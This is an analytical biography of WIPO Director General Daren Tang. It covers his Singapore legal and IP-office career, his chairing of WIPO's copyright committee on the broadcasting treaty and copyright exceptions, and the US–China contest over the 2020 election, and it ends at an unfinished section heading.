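# Daren Tang's career: from Singapore's intellectual property office to Director General of WIPO

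## Government lawyer and head of Singapore's IP office, 1997–2020

Daren Tang (born 1972) is a Singaporean lawyer who has headed the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright, since 1 October 2020. He is its fifth Director General, the elected head of its staff, and began a second six-year term on 1 October 2026. Before WIPO he worked only for the Singapore government, spending fifteen years as a lawyer and then eight at the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS), nearly five of them as its chief executive.

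Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over inventions, brands, designs and creative works. WIPO's *What is Intellectual Property?* (2020) explains that a patent owner decides how, or whether, others may use an invention, in exchange for publishing its technical details. Copyright covers books, music, films and software without registration. A trademark is a sign that distinguishes one firm's goods from another's.

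These rights mostly stop at the border, so an inventor who wants protection in thirty countries has to deal with many patent offices. WIPO runs a system under the Patent Cooperation Treaty that postpones most of that work. The inventor files one application, which counts as filing in more than 150 countries. An approved patent office then searches earlier documents to see whether the invention looks new, and the inventor decides where to pursue a patent. National and regional offices still decide for themselves whether to grant it. WIPO has comparable systems for trademarks and designs, and it charges fees for all three.

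Fees pay for almost everything WIPO does. WIPO's *Proposed Program and Budget for the 2020/21 Biennium* (2019) forecast income of 882.8 million Swiss francs over the two years in which Tang would take over, including 665.6 million from patent applicants, 162 million from trademark owners and 34.8 million, about 4 per cent, from member states' contributions. The proportions have hardly changed since. WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance* forecasts income of 945 million for 2026–27, some 96 per cent of it from fees. Ellen 't Hoen of the group Medicines Law & Policy argued that WIPO exists to serve the public as well as those who seek IP rights, and that so much fee income makes this hard. Her comments appear in *WIPO's Coordination Committee nominates Daren Tang of Singapore* (2020), a collection of reactions to the nomination by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International.

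Under the 1967 convention that established WIPO, the Director General is its chief executive. He runs the secretariat, drafts the programme and budget, appoints the staff and represents the organisation. The Coordination Committee, a group of 83 member states, nominates the Director General and must approve his choice of deputies. He may attend every meeting of the member states but cannot vote. The states negotiate the treaties and pass the budget. Their General Assembly, in which each state has one vote and most decisions need a two-thirds majority, can give him binding instructions, but no single government may do so, including his own. He cannot grant a patent or change any country's copyright law, and his influence lies mostly in what he proposes and whom he hires.

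### Trade talks and a territorial dispute

Tang earned his law degree from the National University of Singapore in 1997 and entered government service the same year. The fullest account of his later career is the CV that Singapore submitted with his candidacy for Director General of WIPO, which WIPO (2020) circulated to its members. It is a campaign document, but several of its claims can be checked against other records.

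Tang spent his first four years as a State Counsel and Deputy Public Prosecutor, with posts at the Attorney-General's Chambers (the government's legal advisers and prosecutors) and the Ministry of Home Affairs. In 2001 he moved to the Ministry of Trade and Industry as a legal consultant and worked on a free trade agreement with the United States, the first US agreement of its kind with an Asian nation. It has 21 chapters and more than 1,400 pages, according to *Quick Facts* from the Office of the US Trade Representative. The two governments concluded it in January 2003, and it took effect a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-Singapore Free Trade Agreement*.

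The CV describes Tang as Singapore's "lead negotiator and legal counsel" for this agreement, which is too broad. In *10th Anniversary of the USSFTA*, the veteran diplomat Tommy Koh spoke as Singapore's chief negotiator and greeted Ong Ye Kung as the deputy chief negotiator. The first round of talks was in December 2000, before Tang joined the ministry, when he was only a few years out of law school. Teams for agreements of this size normally have a separate lead for each subject, so he most likely led on part of the text, which the CV does not name, and advised on the law.

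The agreement's IP chapter went well beyond the minimum standards in the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 1994 TRIPS agreement. It required copyright to last at least seventy years after an author's death, rather than the fifty in TRIPS. It kept makers of generic medicines from relying on the original maker's test data for at least five years after the regulator approved a drug, whereas TRIPS sets no fixed period. It also obliged Singapore to extend a drug patent if the approval process had used up an unreasonable part of its term. Campaigners call such rules "TRIPS-plus". IFAC-3, an American industry committee that advised the US government on IP, strongly supported the chapter and wanted its main provisions included in the other agreements Washington was negotiating.

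Tang returned to the Attorney-General's Chambers in 2003 and spent nine years in its international affairs division, where he worked on trade, tax and investment treaties and on the law of the sea. He earned a master's degree in law with distinction from Georgetown University in Washington in 2006.

The CV also lists him on the legal team that argued "a territorial dispute" at the International Court of Justice. It does not name the dispute, which was the Pedra Branca case. Singapore and Malaysia had asked the court to decide who owned Pedra Branca, a granite island 137 metres long at the eastern entrance to the Straits of Singapore, and two smaller features nearby. The International Court of Justice's *Sovereignty over Pedra Branca/Pulau Batu Puteh, Middle Rocks and South Ledge* (2008) names Tang among Singapore's counsel. He was not one of the eight people who spoke for Singapore at the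 hearings of November 2007, who included the chief justice and the deputy prime minister, so he presumably helped prepare the case. According to Malaysiakini's later summary, the judges gave Pedra Branca to Singapore and Middle Rocks to Malaysia, and left South Ledge to whichever state owns the waters around it.

The judgment lists Tang as a State Counsel, two grades below a colleague who held the senior title, whereas his CV says he was a Senior State Counsel from 2003 to 2012. The CV seems to apply the last grade he reached to the whole nine years. His official biography, WIPO's *Daren Tang*, credits him with "a pivotal role" in resolving international disputes and negotiating key agreements. He did work on important cases while young, but "pivotal" is hard to reconcile with his position on either team.

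### Deputy chief of IPOS, 2012–2015

On 1 August 2012 Tang became deputy chief executive and chief legal counsel of IPOS, which registers patents, trademarks and designs and advises the government on IP law. IPOS is a separate public body under the Ministry of Law, though his CVs list this post and the next under "Ministry of Law". He oversaw the registries and the development of the rules they apply, and was responsible for all of Singapore's international IP negotiations, according to the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Appointment of new Chief Executive, Intellectual Property Office of Singapore* (2015).

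The office was already changing when Tang arrived. In 2013 the government adopted the IP Hub Master Plan, a ten-year plan to make Singapore a centre where companies from across Asia would file for IP, trade it and resolve disputes over it. In 2014 WIPO appointed IPOS to search and examine international patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. IPOS was the nineteenth office in the world to be appointed, and the first in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Applicants could now get an initial opinion on whether an invention was new from examiners in Singapore, whose reports examiners in other countries would read.

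Tang's CV lists the plan and the appointment among the projects he oversaw. In 2015 the ministry gave the main credit for the appointment to his superior, Tan Yih San, who had been chief executive since 2011. Tan had built up a staff of examiners inside IPOS and moved Singapore to a "positive grant" system, in which an application has to pass examination before it becomes a patent. Both accounts can be true, since a deputy can oversee what his chief decides. But the most solid institutional change in these years happened under Tan, when IPOS went from relying on foreign examiners to examining for others.

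During this period, IPOS also rebuilt its filing system as a single online platform, and Singapore joined the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets people make and share accessible copies of books for blind readers without the copyright owner's permission. Tang led the talks on the IP chapter of Singapore's agreement with the European Union to their conclusion. According to his CV, he also chaired IP negotiations for two larger pacts, the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership.

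Critics of strict IP rules have these trade talks in mind when they complain about Singapore. Sangeeta Shashikant, legal adviser to the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, told Knowledge Ecology International in 2020 that Singapore was known for a "very pro-intellectual property stance" and often promoted TRIPS-plus positions. She argued that such positions undermine TRIPS, which is meant to balance the interests of producers and users of technology. Critics worry most about medicines. Brook Baker of Health GAP, which campaigns for access to treatment, said in the same collection that many poorer countries still do not use the options TRIPS leaves them, such as letting another maker produce a patented drug without the owner's consent. Each TRIPS-plus clause a country signs reduces those options.

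The opposing argument, about exports and investment, is that a firm is more likely to enter a new market if it can get and enforce its rights there on familiar terms. The Trans-Pacific Partnership would have made that easier, according to *Singapore*, an article in the trade magazine Managing IP. It quotes Tang, by then chief executive of IPOS, calling the pact's IP chapter "the TRIPs of our time". Like the US agreement, the chapter included copyright for seventy years after the author's death. When the United States left the pact in 2017, the remaining countries, including Singapore, suspended that rule and several others on IP, which suggests that much of the strictness had been included to secure American membership.

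Whether strict intellectual property rules help a country depends largely on what it sells. Singapore is small and rich and wants to attract companies that own patents, so strict rules do it little harm and make it more appealing to those companies. A country that imports nearly all its medicines gets the higher prices but little of the investment. Tang was negotiating for his government and did not set its policy alone, so the criticism applies to Singapore more than to him, although he does not sound like a reluctant advocate.

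### Chief executive, 2015–2020

Tang took over from Tan on 16 November 2015. In 2017 he updated the IP Hub Master Plan to extend IPOS's remit to commercialisation, which means helping firms earn money from their IP. IPOS then began to advise companies on IP strategy and analyse patent data, worked with private insurers on cover for IP, helped a local university set up a postgraduate programme in IP and innovation management, and released a mobile app for trademark applications that it described as the world's first. According to the CV, it trained 5,000 people in 2018 and "engaged" 800 enterprises in 2017 and 2018. These figures measure activity and don't show how many of the 800 went on to license a patent or borrow against one, which would be the test of a commercialisation policy.

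The CV also credits Tang with legislation to strengthen mediation and make the courts more accessible to small firms, which often cannot afford to sue over a patent. In 2019 Parliament passed the Intellectual Property (Dispute Resolution) Act, which brought most civil IP cases together in the High Court and confirmed that parties may settle IP disputes by arbitration. The simplified court track for smaller claims opened only in 2022, after Tang had left.

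In one of two 2019 measures on artificial intelligence, IPOS offered from 26 April to grant patents on AI inventions within six months, instead of the usual two years or more. Its announcement, which appears as ASEAN IP's *Accelerated Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), called this the fastest service in the world. IPOS set the scheme to run for two years with at most 50 applications a year, though it kept the right to change the number, according to a law firm's note, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IPOS launches initiative to accelerate grants of AI-related patent applications* (2019). Another Managing IP *Singapore* column reported that the Chinese company Alibaba got an AI patent through the scheme in three months.

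The AI scheme was meant to last two years but ended within about one. In 2020 IPOS merged it and a similar scheme for financial technology into a general fast track, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IPOS offers SG Patent Fast Track, world's fastest patent application-to-grant process*. That programme was open to every field of technology and ran from May 2020 until the end of 2024, according to WIPO's *Expedited Examination Programs of IP Offices*. IPOS kept the fast-track approach after Tang left. It started a successor programme in May 2025, stopped taking new requests in January 2026 and began taking them again on 1 September, as it announced in IPOS's *SG Patents Fast and SG Trade Marks Fast to Resume Acceptance* (2026).

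The copyright measure has lasted longer. Text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of text or data, usually requires copying the material first, and copying without permission can infringe copyright even if nobody reads the copies. IPOS and the Ministry of Law began reviewing the law in 2016, and the ministry's *Public Consultation on Proposed Changes to Copyright Regime in Singapore* already listed text and data mining as a topic. Their joint report, *Singapore Copyright Review*, came out in January 2019 and recommended an exception that would let people copy works for data analysis without the owner's permission. According to WIPO's *Singapore's biggest copyright reform in 30 years*, the exception would cover commercial as well as non-commercial work, which made it generous.

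Most respondents to the consultation were in favour. They reasoned that data mining treats a work as a source of facts and does not compete with it as something to read or watch, according to the ministry, which is quoted in Computer Weekly's *Singapore to revise copyright law in data analytics boost*. That argument was easier to make in 2019 than it is now, when generative models trained on copied text and pictures produce text and pictures themselves. The ministry and IPOS published a draft law in February 2021 with the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Public Consultation on the Proposed Copyright Bill* (2021), and Parliament passed the Copyright Act 2021 that September. Its exception, called "computational data analysis", applies only if the user had lawful access to the material. Tang's office had helped to design the exception, which became law under his successors.

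The review also suggests that Singapore did not always want stricter IP. The country was widening what users could do with copyrighted works at home while defending longer and stronger rights in trade talks. Gerald Leitner, head of the international library federation, who wanted more freedom for research and education, praised Tang's "great record of modernising reform at the national level".

### From registry to "innovation agency"?

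Nearly every official account of these years claims that Tang transformed IPOS. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wrote that Tang had changed it "from a regulator into an innovation agency" in his November 2019 letter proposing Tang for WIPO, which WIPO (2019) passed on to governments. The CV enclosed with the letter has a longer version of the claim. The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Appointment of new Chief Executive, Intellectual Property Office of Singapore* (2020), which announced his departure, repeats the CV's sentence almost word for word, and his WIPO biography has it too. All four documents come from Tang, his government or his employer, and they look like one claim copied three times.

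It would be fairer to say that Tang widened IPOS's work than that he transformed the office. IPOS took on commercialisation in 2017, and a firm that went there in 2019 could get advice it would not have found a decade earlier. But the office remained a registry and a regulator, as it is today, and the broadening began before Tang was in charge. Even the "national-level IP skills and jobs framework", listed in his CV as a world first from his years as chief executive, had a forerunner in the IP Competency Framework, which the ministry credited to Tan in 2015.

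The rankings give the claim less support than they seem to. These are the ones in his nomination CV, with the ministry's own statements from the start and the end of his time as chief executive:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Law, November 2015 | Singapore's IP regime "one of the best worldwide and the top in Asia" under Tan |
| Nomination CV | Second in the world for IP protection, World Economic Forum, 2018/2019 |
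| Nomination CV | IPOS Asia's most innovative IP office and second in the world, *World Trademark Review*, 2019 |
| Nomination CV | Singapore in the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, 2015 to 2019 |
| Ministry of Law, June 2020 | Singapore had risen to the top in Asia for IP protection, World Economic Forum, under Tang |

In 2020, the ministry's top official praised Tang for Singapore's rise to a position that the ministry had said the country already held when it announced his appointment in 2015. The two statements may rest on different rankings, since the 2015 one names none, or Singapore may have slipped and recovered in between. Neither would amount to much of a transformation. The Global Innovation Index is no better as evidence, because it measures whole economies, WIPO itself publishes it, and the 2015 edition came out before Tang took over.

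The *World Trademark Review* result deserves more weight because it comes from a trade publication with no stake in Tang's candidacy and rates the office, not the country as the other rankings do. It shows that IPOS was doing well in 2019, but the CV gives no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that was new. When Singapore later nominated Tang for a second term at WIPO, the Singapore Ministry of Law's *Curriculum Vitae of Mr Daren Tang* included the same IPOS posts and dates but none of the rankings.

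## Chairing WIPO's copyright committee, 2017–2020

While he ran IPOS, Tang also chaired the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR), where WIPO's member states negotiate copyright rules. The Marrakesh Treaty for blind readers began there. All member states belong to the committee, and publishers, broadcasters, libraries and campaign groups attend as observers. The committee cannot adopt a treaty itself, but it can agree on a draft and recommend that the General Assembly call a diplomatic conference, where states complete the negotiations and adopt the treaty.

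States in the committee decide by consensus, so a determined group of countries can hold up almost anything. The chair can't make anyone give way, but he can choose how to word a disagreement. He consults the coordinators of the regional groups and runs the informal sessions where most of the bargaining happens. He then writes up the results in a non-binding "chair's text", which gives his own reading of the talks. At the end of the week he issues a summary, which the committee notes but does not approve.

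The regional groups had agreed on Tang before the 34th session opened in Geneva on 1 May 2017, and the delegates elected him unanimously, according to *WIPO SCCR 34 May 1, 2017 Day 1* (2017), a partial transcript by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI). He succeeded Martín Moscoso of Peru, who had served two terms. Tang's term ran until the opening of the 38th session, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2017). Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described it as a two-year appointment for 2017 and 2018 in *Chief Executive of IPOS Elected as Chairman of United Nations Committee* (2017).

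That explains why he appears as the "outgoing" chair in a September 2018 report, KEI's *WIPO General Assembly 2018 adopts decision on work plan for Broadcasting Treaty* (2018). But the committee elected him again when its 38th session opened in April 2019, this time until the opening of the 42nd, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2019). The 42nd session did not meet until May 2022, and Tang must have given up the chair by 1 October 2020, when he became Director General. An acting chair helped prepare the draft treaty that WIPO (2022) issued for the 42nd session.

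### The broadcasting treaty

Signal piracy occurs when, for example, somebody captures a television channel's broadcast of a football match and streams it on a website. The channel has paid to show the match, but the league may own the copyright in the pictures, in which case the channel may have to rely on the league to sue. Broadcasters want their own right in the signal, whatever programme it carries. The Rome Convention of 1961 already gives them some protection, but it was written before the internet existed.

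WIPO held a symposium on protecting broadcasters in Manila in 1997, and the subject has been on the committee's agenda since 1998, according to the introduction to a later draft treaty (WIPO, 2026). One reason for the delay is that viewing habits kept changing while states negotiated. A treaty against the theft of live signals would have covered most of what broadcasters did in 1998, but by 2017 they also had catch-up services and online archives to protect. The General Assembly had tried to contain the problem in 2006 and 2007 by limiting the treaty to signals and traditional broadcasters, and states have argued ever since about what falls within those limits.

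When Tang took over, the hardest dispute was about "deferred transmission", meaning anything a broadcaster makes available later, including on-demand programmes. Few states objected to protecting a live signal, or one delayed a few hours for another time zone, but the European Union wanted broader protection. States also disagreed about whether broadcasters should get an exclusive right to authorise retransmission, or whether a country could protect them by other legal means.

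The drafts did not count transmission over computer networks as "broadcasting", so a company that only streams would get no rights. But a traditional broadcaster could act against retransmission "by any means", including on a pirate's website. How far the same protection would cover the broadcaster's own online services remained an open question.

Tang inherited a consolidated text from Moscoso. On his second day he told delegates that they were not ready to recommend a conference, and proposed turning the chair's text into a committee text belonging to all of them. Russia and China supported him, while the African and Latin American groups asked for time. The EU accepted the idea but complained that he was letting new proposals into a document that earlier sessions had worked to shorten. Tang replied that a text for some 190 countries would naturally contain more than one person's text,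 and offered to mark the new parts in colour. KEI's *SCCR 34 Update on Progress of Broadcasting, Cablecasting and Webcasting Treaty Progress* (2017) records the exchange and concludes that the treaty had stalled again.

By the end of the week, Tang's new version, now in three parts, was still "a document of the Chair" rather than the committee text he had wanted, and every later version he produced had the same status. Russia's delegate, who had been on the committee for more than ten years, had urged him to negotiate in open session because a whole day of informal talks had produced nothing. China agreed, but Tang kept the informal sessions.

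In February 2018 Tang issued a version of the broadcasting treaty text based on talks the previous November. The reporter Catherine Saez noted in *New Chair's Text On WIPO Broadcasting Treaty Reflects Country Proposals* (2018) that the main part had barely changed. A second part collected proposals from states, including one to protect signals for 20 years instead of 50 and another to put cable and wireless under a single definition. The text no longer contained articles on cultural diversity and competition, which Brazil had asked Tang to include. A source told Saez that delegates had only lightly discussed them.

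The June 2018 text moved the single definition into the main part and left the length of protection open, at 50 years, 20 years or another term. It also included a more useful proposal to divide deferred transmission into types. WIPO's working draft, *Revised Consolidated Text on Definitions, Object of Protection, Rights to Be Granted* (2018), distinguished repeats and catch-up services from online extras, such as a second match shown only on the web, and from on-demand catalogues with no link to the schedule. Countries would have to protect catch-up services and give the extras some form of protection, but could choose whether to protect the catalogues.

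In November 2018 Tang combined the proposals for a broadcasting treaty into one document. "We just want to make sure it's all in one place," he told William New (2018), in *New Draft Of WIPO Broadcasting Treaty Consolidates Proposals*. Argentina had proposed reducing the types of deferred transmission to two, with compulsory protection for catch-up and optional protection for the rest. The United States had proposed letting a country narrow the exclusive right if its copyright law supplied the missing protection. WIPO's *Revised Consolidated Text* (2018) includes both ideas as alternatives to the older wording and leaves the length of protection undecided. Tang said that states largely agreed on protecting signals sent to the broadcaster before transmission, but that deferred transmission remained "the single most important policy issue". He revised the text again in April 2019.

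KEI, which opposed the treaty, attacked the June version in *Chairman Daren Tang circulates new Broadcast treaty text, and it's bad* (2018). It argued that every transmission would start a new term of protection, so a channel that kept repeating an old film could control its broadcasts of it forever. It also called the exclusion of internet companies perhaps a "fiction", since a streaming service could qualify as a broadcaster by buying a small station. The music service Pandora had once bought a radio station in South Dakota, though for a different reason. KEI objected most to the terms for exceptions. Under the draft, countries "may" allow the same uses as under copyright law but "shall" limit them to special cases that neither conflict with normal exploitation of the signal nor unreasonably harm the broadcaster. KEI accused Tang of making "no effort" to address the public's right to use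 the material.

The point about exceptions is the strongest of these. Tang printed the clause without the brackets that usually mark disagreement between states, and the November text omits a list of uses presumed acceptable, including teaching and library preservation. He may not have dropped the list himself, since its proponents had said they would replace it. But "no effort" is an exaggeration. KEI had praised one proposal, which would stop digital locks from blocking lawful uses, and in November Tang moved it into the main text, in brackets. The EU had also criticised him in 2017 for being too ready to include other people's proposals.

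### Three decisions on a conference

Tang's clearest achievement as chair was getting states to agree, three times in less than a year, on wording about a diplomatic conference. In June 2018, an early version of the committee's recommendation aimed for a conference by the end of 2019, but delegates removed the date, according to *WIPO Edges Toward High-Level Meeting To Finish Treaty On IP Rights* (New, 2018). At the General Assembly that September, Tang ran the informal talks that produced a compromise, which the Assembly adopted two days later. The committee agreed on a further recommendation in April 2019.

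| Decision | What states agreed to do | Timetable | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCCR, June 2018 | Invite the Assembly to "consider appropriate action" towards a conference | None | Consensus on objectives, specific scope and object of protection |
| General Assembly, 28 September 2018 | Tell the SCCR to make "best efforts" to agree, then take stock | Two sessions, the second in April 2019 | Consensus on outstanding issues before the SCCR proposes that the Assembly approve a date and venue |
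| SCCR, April 2019 | Ask the Assembly to invite the SCCR to continue work towards a conference | "Aiming for" 2020/2021 | Consensus on fundamental issues, including specific scope, object of protection and rights |

The September decision was the most demanding of the three because it set a deadline and a condition. If states reached consensus by April 2019, the committee would recommend that the Assembly approve a date and a place. In its April recommendation, the committee noted "steady progress" but proposed neither a date nor a place, so the condition had not been met.

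The April 2019 wording added a target period, a year or two later than the one delegates had struck out in June 2018. The conditions had also grown. The June text gave the fundamental issues as "objectives, specific scope and object of protection", and introduced them with "that is", which made the list closed. By April 2019 "objectives" had gone, "rights to be granted" had been added, and the list began with "including", so a state could add to it. Anyone opposed to a conference could comfortably agree to this wording. Scope, object and rights were also the matters on which states had disagreed when Tang arrived.

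The target period passed without a conference. In May 2022 a later chair proposed three days of technical workshops, Creative Industries News (2022) reported. Péter Labody of Hungary, one of Tang's vice-chairs from 2019, now chairs the committee. In May 2026 it asked him to write out options on the main disputes for its 49th session, scheduled for 30 November to 4 December, according to WIPO's *Summary by the Chair* (2026). One of these disputes, over articles that would give broadcasters rights over recordings of their signals and over stored programmes, is close to the old argument about deferred transmission.

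The EU still wants a conference, and so does the Philippines, where the talks began, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH presses WIPO to finalize long-delayed Broadcasting Treaty* (2026). The United States says the draft exceeds the Assembly's mandate. In July 2026 Sylvie Forbin, the WIPO deputy responsible for copyright, told the Assembly that after more than 27 years without a conclusion it was "time to take stock", according to Third World Network's *WIPO* (2026).

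Tang made some progress on the substance. By November 2018, states had replaced two definitions of broadcasting with one, nearly agreed on how to treat signals before transmission, and defined the choice about catch-up services more precisely. He did not get them to agree on the main dispute, but neither have his successors in six years, which suggests that the chair was not the main obstacle.

### Exceptions for libraries and schools

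The other long-running item was limitations and exceptions, the rules that allow some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. Most countries have such rules, but they differ. A library allowed to copy a decaying book may be unable to send the copy to a library abroad, and a teacher whose students log in from several countries may have to follow several sets of rules. Libraries, archives and educators therefore wanted an international minimum set of exceptions, much as the Marrakesh Treaty had provided for blind readers.

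The committee accepted a Chilean work plan on the subject in 2005, and in 2012 the General Assembly told it to work towards an "appropriate international legal instrument or instruments". The wording leaves open whether the result should be binding. Wolters Kluwer's *WIPO SCCR Breakthroughs on Copyright L&Es and Broadcast* (2026) traces this history. The EU and the United States have opposed a binding instrument, arguing that existing treaties leave countries enough freedom. Organisations that sell licences to copy books add that licensing already gives schools and libraries access.

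At Tang's first session, an earlier meeting's informal charts of the topics under discussion became numbered documents of the chair. The committee put off deciding whether to adopt them as its own working documents. It also asked the secretariat to draft two action plans, one for libraries and archives and the other for education, research and people with disabilities. Tang brought draft plans to the May–June 2018 session, where delegates amended them and accepted them as the basis for further work.

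The plans ran until the 39th session in October 2019 and consisted largely of research and meetings. Scholars sorted national exceptions for libraries, archives, museums and education by kind, and presented these "typologies" to delegates. WIPO also arranged regional seminars in Singapore, Nairobi and Santo Domingo between April and July 2019, and a conference in Geneva that October, according to the International Publishers Association (2019).

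This work was orderly, and states that disagreed about a treaty could all accept it. It is less clear whether the committee needed it. When Tang took the chair, Francis Gurry, then Director General, told delegates that they already had "an enormous amount of information" and should now analyse it and decide what they wanted. The typologies did at least provide analysis. But states had put forward many draft texts between 2012 and 2018, and from 2019 the committee turned to information sessions instead, as Wolters Kluwer notes. WIPO then suspended rule-making during the pandemic.

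On exceptions, Tang changed only the procedure, arguably for the worse from the viewpoint of those who wanted a treaty. He could not have forced unwilling governments to negotiate. Still, he secured a target date for the broadcasting treaty, though a weak one, while the plans on exceptions led only to more discussion.

The committee resumed work on actual wording in 2026. In May it asked Labody to prepare an informal document on preservation, education and people with disabilities for the 49th session. In *Work on L&Es greenlighted at WIPO*, Teresa Hackett (2026), who runs the copyright programme at the library organisation EIFL, called this an important breakthrough. Two months later the United States told the General Assembly that it opposed any text-based discussions on exceptions, while the EU would consider only non-binding instruments. The African Group wants exceptions and the broadcasting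 treaty to advance together, so a deadlock over exceptions could also hold up the treaty. The two treaties that WIPO's members adopted in 2024 were on other subjects.

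## The contested election of 2020

Francis Gurry, the Australian who had run WIPO since 2008, was due to leave office on 30 September 2020. Under WIPO's convention, the Coordination Committee nominates one person at a time until the General Assembly appoints a nominee as the successor. The nominee also needs a majority in the assemblies of the Paris Union and the Berne Union, whose members have joined the main treaties on industrial property (patents, trademarks and designs) and copyright, respectively. The term must be at least six years and is renewable, according to WIPO's *Appointment of the Director General* (2020).

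WIPO's *Appointment of the Director General in 2020* (2019) sets out the more detailed rules. Only a government can propose a candidate, who must be one of its nationals. The committee should agree by consensus if possible, but the rules provide for a secret ballot because a vote will probably be needed. After each round, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, or the last two or three if the field is large, until two remain for the final round. In October 2019 member states kept this system but moved the meetings earlier, so that a new Director General would have at least four months to choose deputies, whose terms now end on the same day as his.

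The post does not rotate among regions. None of the four previous heads had come from Asia. Three had come from developed countries and one from Africa, as Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO Election Who Will Run To Be The Next DG* (2019) pointed out.

### From ten candidates to five

Ten governments had proposed candidates by the 30 December 2019 deadline, Kazakhstan first and Singapore second. Four withdrew their candidates before the committee met: Estonia on 22 January, Argentina on 4 February, Nigeria on 12 February and Japan on 14 February, according to WIPO's *Election of the Director General in 2020*. Kazakhstan withdrew Saule Tlevlessova, the head of the Eurasian Patent Office, on the day of the vote. That left Tang, Wang Binying of China, Edward Kwakwa of Ghana, Marco Alemán of Colombia and Ivo Gagliuffi, who ran Peru's competition and IP authority.

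Outside pressure may have contributed to some of these withdrawals. While all ten candidates were still officially in the race, Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post article *Horse trading and arm twisting as US battles China* that Washington, Brussels, Tokyo and Taipei were gathering support for Tang and pressing the Japanese and Estonian candidates to stand down. Both later withdrew. Some Western officials, including President Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, had also urged Brazil to back José Graça-Aranha, a Brazilian senior WIPO official, but Brazil declined for domestic political reasons. Insiders told Magnier that the real contest was between Tang and Wang.

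Wang knew WIPO far better. She had studied law at Columbia and Berkeley and worked on company registration and trademarks for the Chinese government before joining WIPO in 1992. She rose through its Asia bureau and the Director General's office, and had been Deputy Director General for brands and designs since 2009, according to the CV that WIPO circulated with China's nomination. She would have been the first woman to lead the organisation.

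Tang had chaired a WIPO committee but had never been on its staff. After his appointment, the library organisation EIFL (2020) described him as the first Director General appointed from outside WIPO. He was 47, twenty years younger than Wang. His advantage was that he had run a national office, so he knew WIPO as its customers do. He also had ties with China, which made it hard for Beijing to call him a hostile candidate. He speaks Chinese, and his CV says he set up an IP partnership in Guangzhou as a member of a council for cooperation between Singapore and Guangdong province.

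A week before the vote, Wang was "widely seen as the front runner", according to the South China Morning Post's *UN intellectual property agency the latest battleground* (2020). The newspaper gave no count of promised votes, which would have been unreliable because the ballot was secret.

### The American case against Wang

WIPO received China's nomination on 14 November 2019. Nextgov's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns About a China-Led World Intellectual Property Organization* (2019) reported the first organised American objection in December. Senators Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton and Representatives Jimmy Panetta and Mike Gallagher, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Trump that a country with China's record of trade secret theft, corporate espionage and forced technology transfer should not lead global IP policy. Senate Democrats' *Bipartisan Lawmakers Urge President Trump To Oppose China’s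 Bid* has the full text of the letter. On 2 March 2020, two days before the vote, Cotton, Schumer and two other senators sent Secretary of State Mike Pompeo a similar letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues Urge Pompeo to Oppose China’s Nominee to WIPO* (2020).

Both letters mentioned that China's Huawei had filed more international patent applications in 2018 than any other company. This is a strange argument against appointing a Chinese official, because a firm with so many unpublished applications at WIPO has as much reason as anyone to want them kept secret.

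The White House trade adviser, Peter Navarro, made the administration's case in the Financial Times on 23 February. He thought it would be "a terrible mistake" to let a Chinese official run the agency (reposted by Emirates Advocates, 2020). He blamed China for 85 per cent of the counterfeits that US border officials seize, and put the cost of Chinese IP theft to the American economy at $225 billion to $600 billion a year. Counterfeit goods do not pass through WIPO, however. His argument about WIPO itself was that it holds unpublished patent applications from all over the world.

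An international application stays secret until WIPO publishes it, normally 18 months after the first filing. Until then, anyone who could read it would learn about a new technology before competitors did. James Pooley, an American and formerly WIPO's deputy in charge of patents, said that a determined Director General could probably get past the technical safeguards. The system holds about 250,000 applications, according to the Financial Times report *US-backed candidate nominated to lead UN body after anti-China campaign* (Manson and Riordan, 2020).

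The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative think tank in Washington, argued that China imposes its policies through its nationals in international organisations and punishes those who do not comply. So even if Wang had good intentions, she might have to choose between WIPO's rules and her own safety.

Mark Cohen, who taught law at Berkeley and had been the IP attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, examined these arguments on his blog, China IPR. He had known Wang since his time at the embassy and considered her "eminently technically qualified". He thought most of the talk of "IP theft" was irrelevant. WIPO administers no treaty on trade secrets and cannot penalise a country for stealing them. The WTO, however, can hear such a complaint under TRIPS. A Chinese Director General would therefore have had little power to obstruct American policy on theft.

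Cohen took the risk to unpublished applications more seriously. He quoted Pooley's 2016 testimony to Congress that Gurry ran WIPO without effective oversight, had sent computer equipment to North Korea and had made secret agreements to open offices in China and Russia. If one Director General could do these things, another might be able to misuse confidential files. But Cohen found the risk "hard to quantify" and knew of no direct accusation against Wang.

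His main example of a stolen invention shows the difficulty. The company Bonumose filed an international patent application on the sweetener tagatose in September 2016, and it remained confidential until April 2017. In November 2016 an institute in Tianjin filed a very similar one. In court, Bonumose accused a scientist and a company with access to its secrets of selling them to the institute, but it did not accuse WIPO of a leak.

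Wang's CV lists WIPO's "security system" among her responsibilities there from 2006 to 2009, which neither side seems to have mentioned. The CV does not explain what that covered, and a Director General would have had wider powers, but WIPO had already trusted her with a sensitive job.

A former director of WIPO's Patent Cooperation Treaty office, who had worked with Wang, commented below Cohen's post that the American criticism of her was "entirely misplaced". Cohen was more worried that she would continue Gurry's policies, since Gurry had often praised China's state-led approach to IP. Magnier had quoted Cohen as saying that if Wang stepped into "those shoes", within ten years the IP system would no longer be based on markets. Cohen complained that the newspaper had presented this as opposition to Wang, when he was criticizing Gurry.

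The American case therefore supported better controls at WIPO much more strongly than it supported opposing Wang. Cohen recommended such controls whoever won. The Heritage Foundation's point is harder to answer because no personal record could disprove it, but for the same reason it would exclude any Chinese candidate.

### Threats and offers

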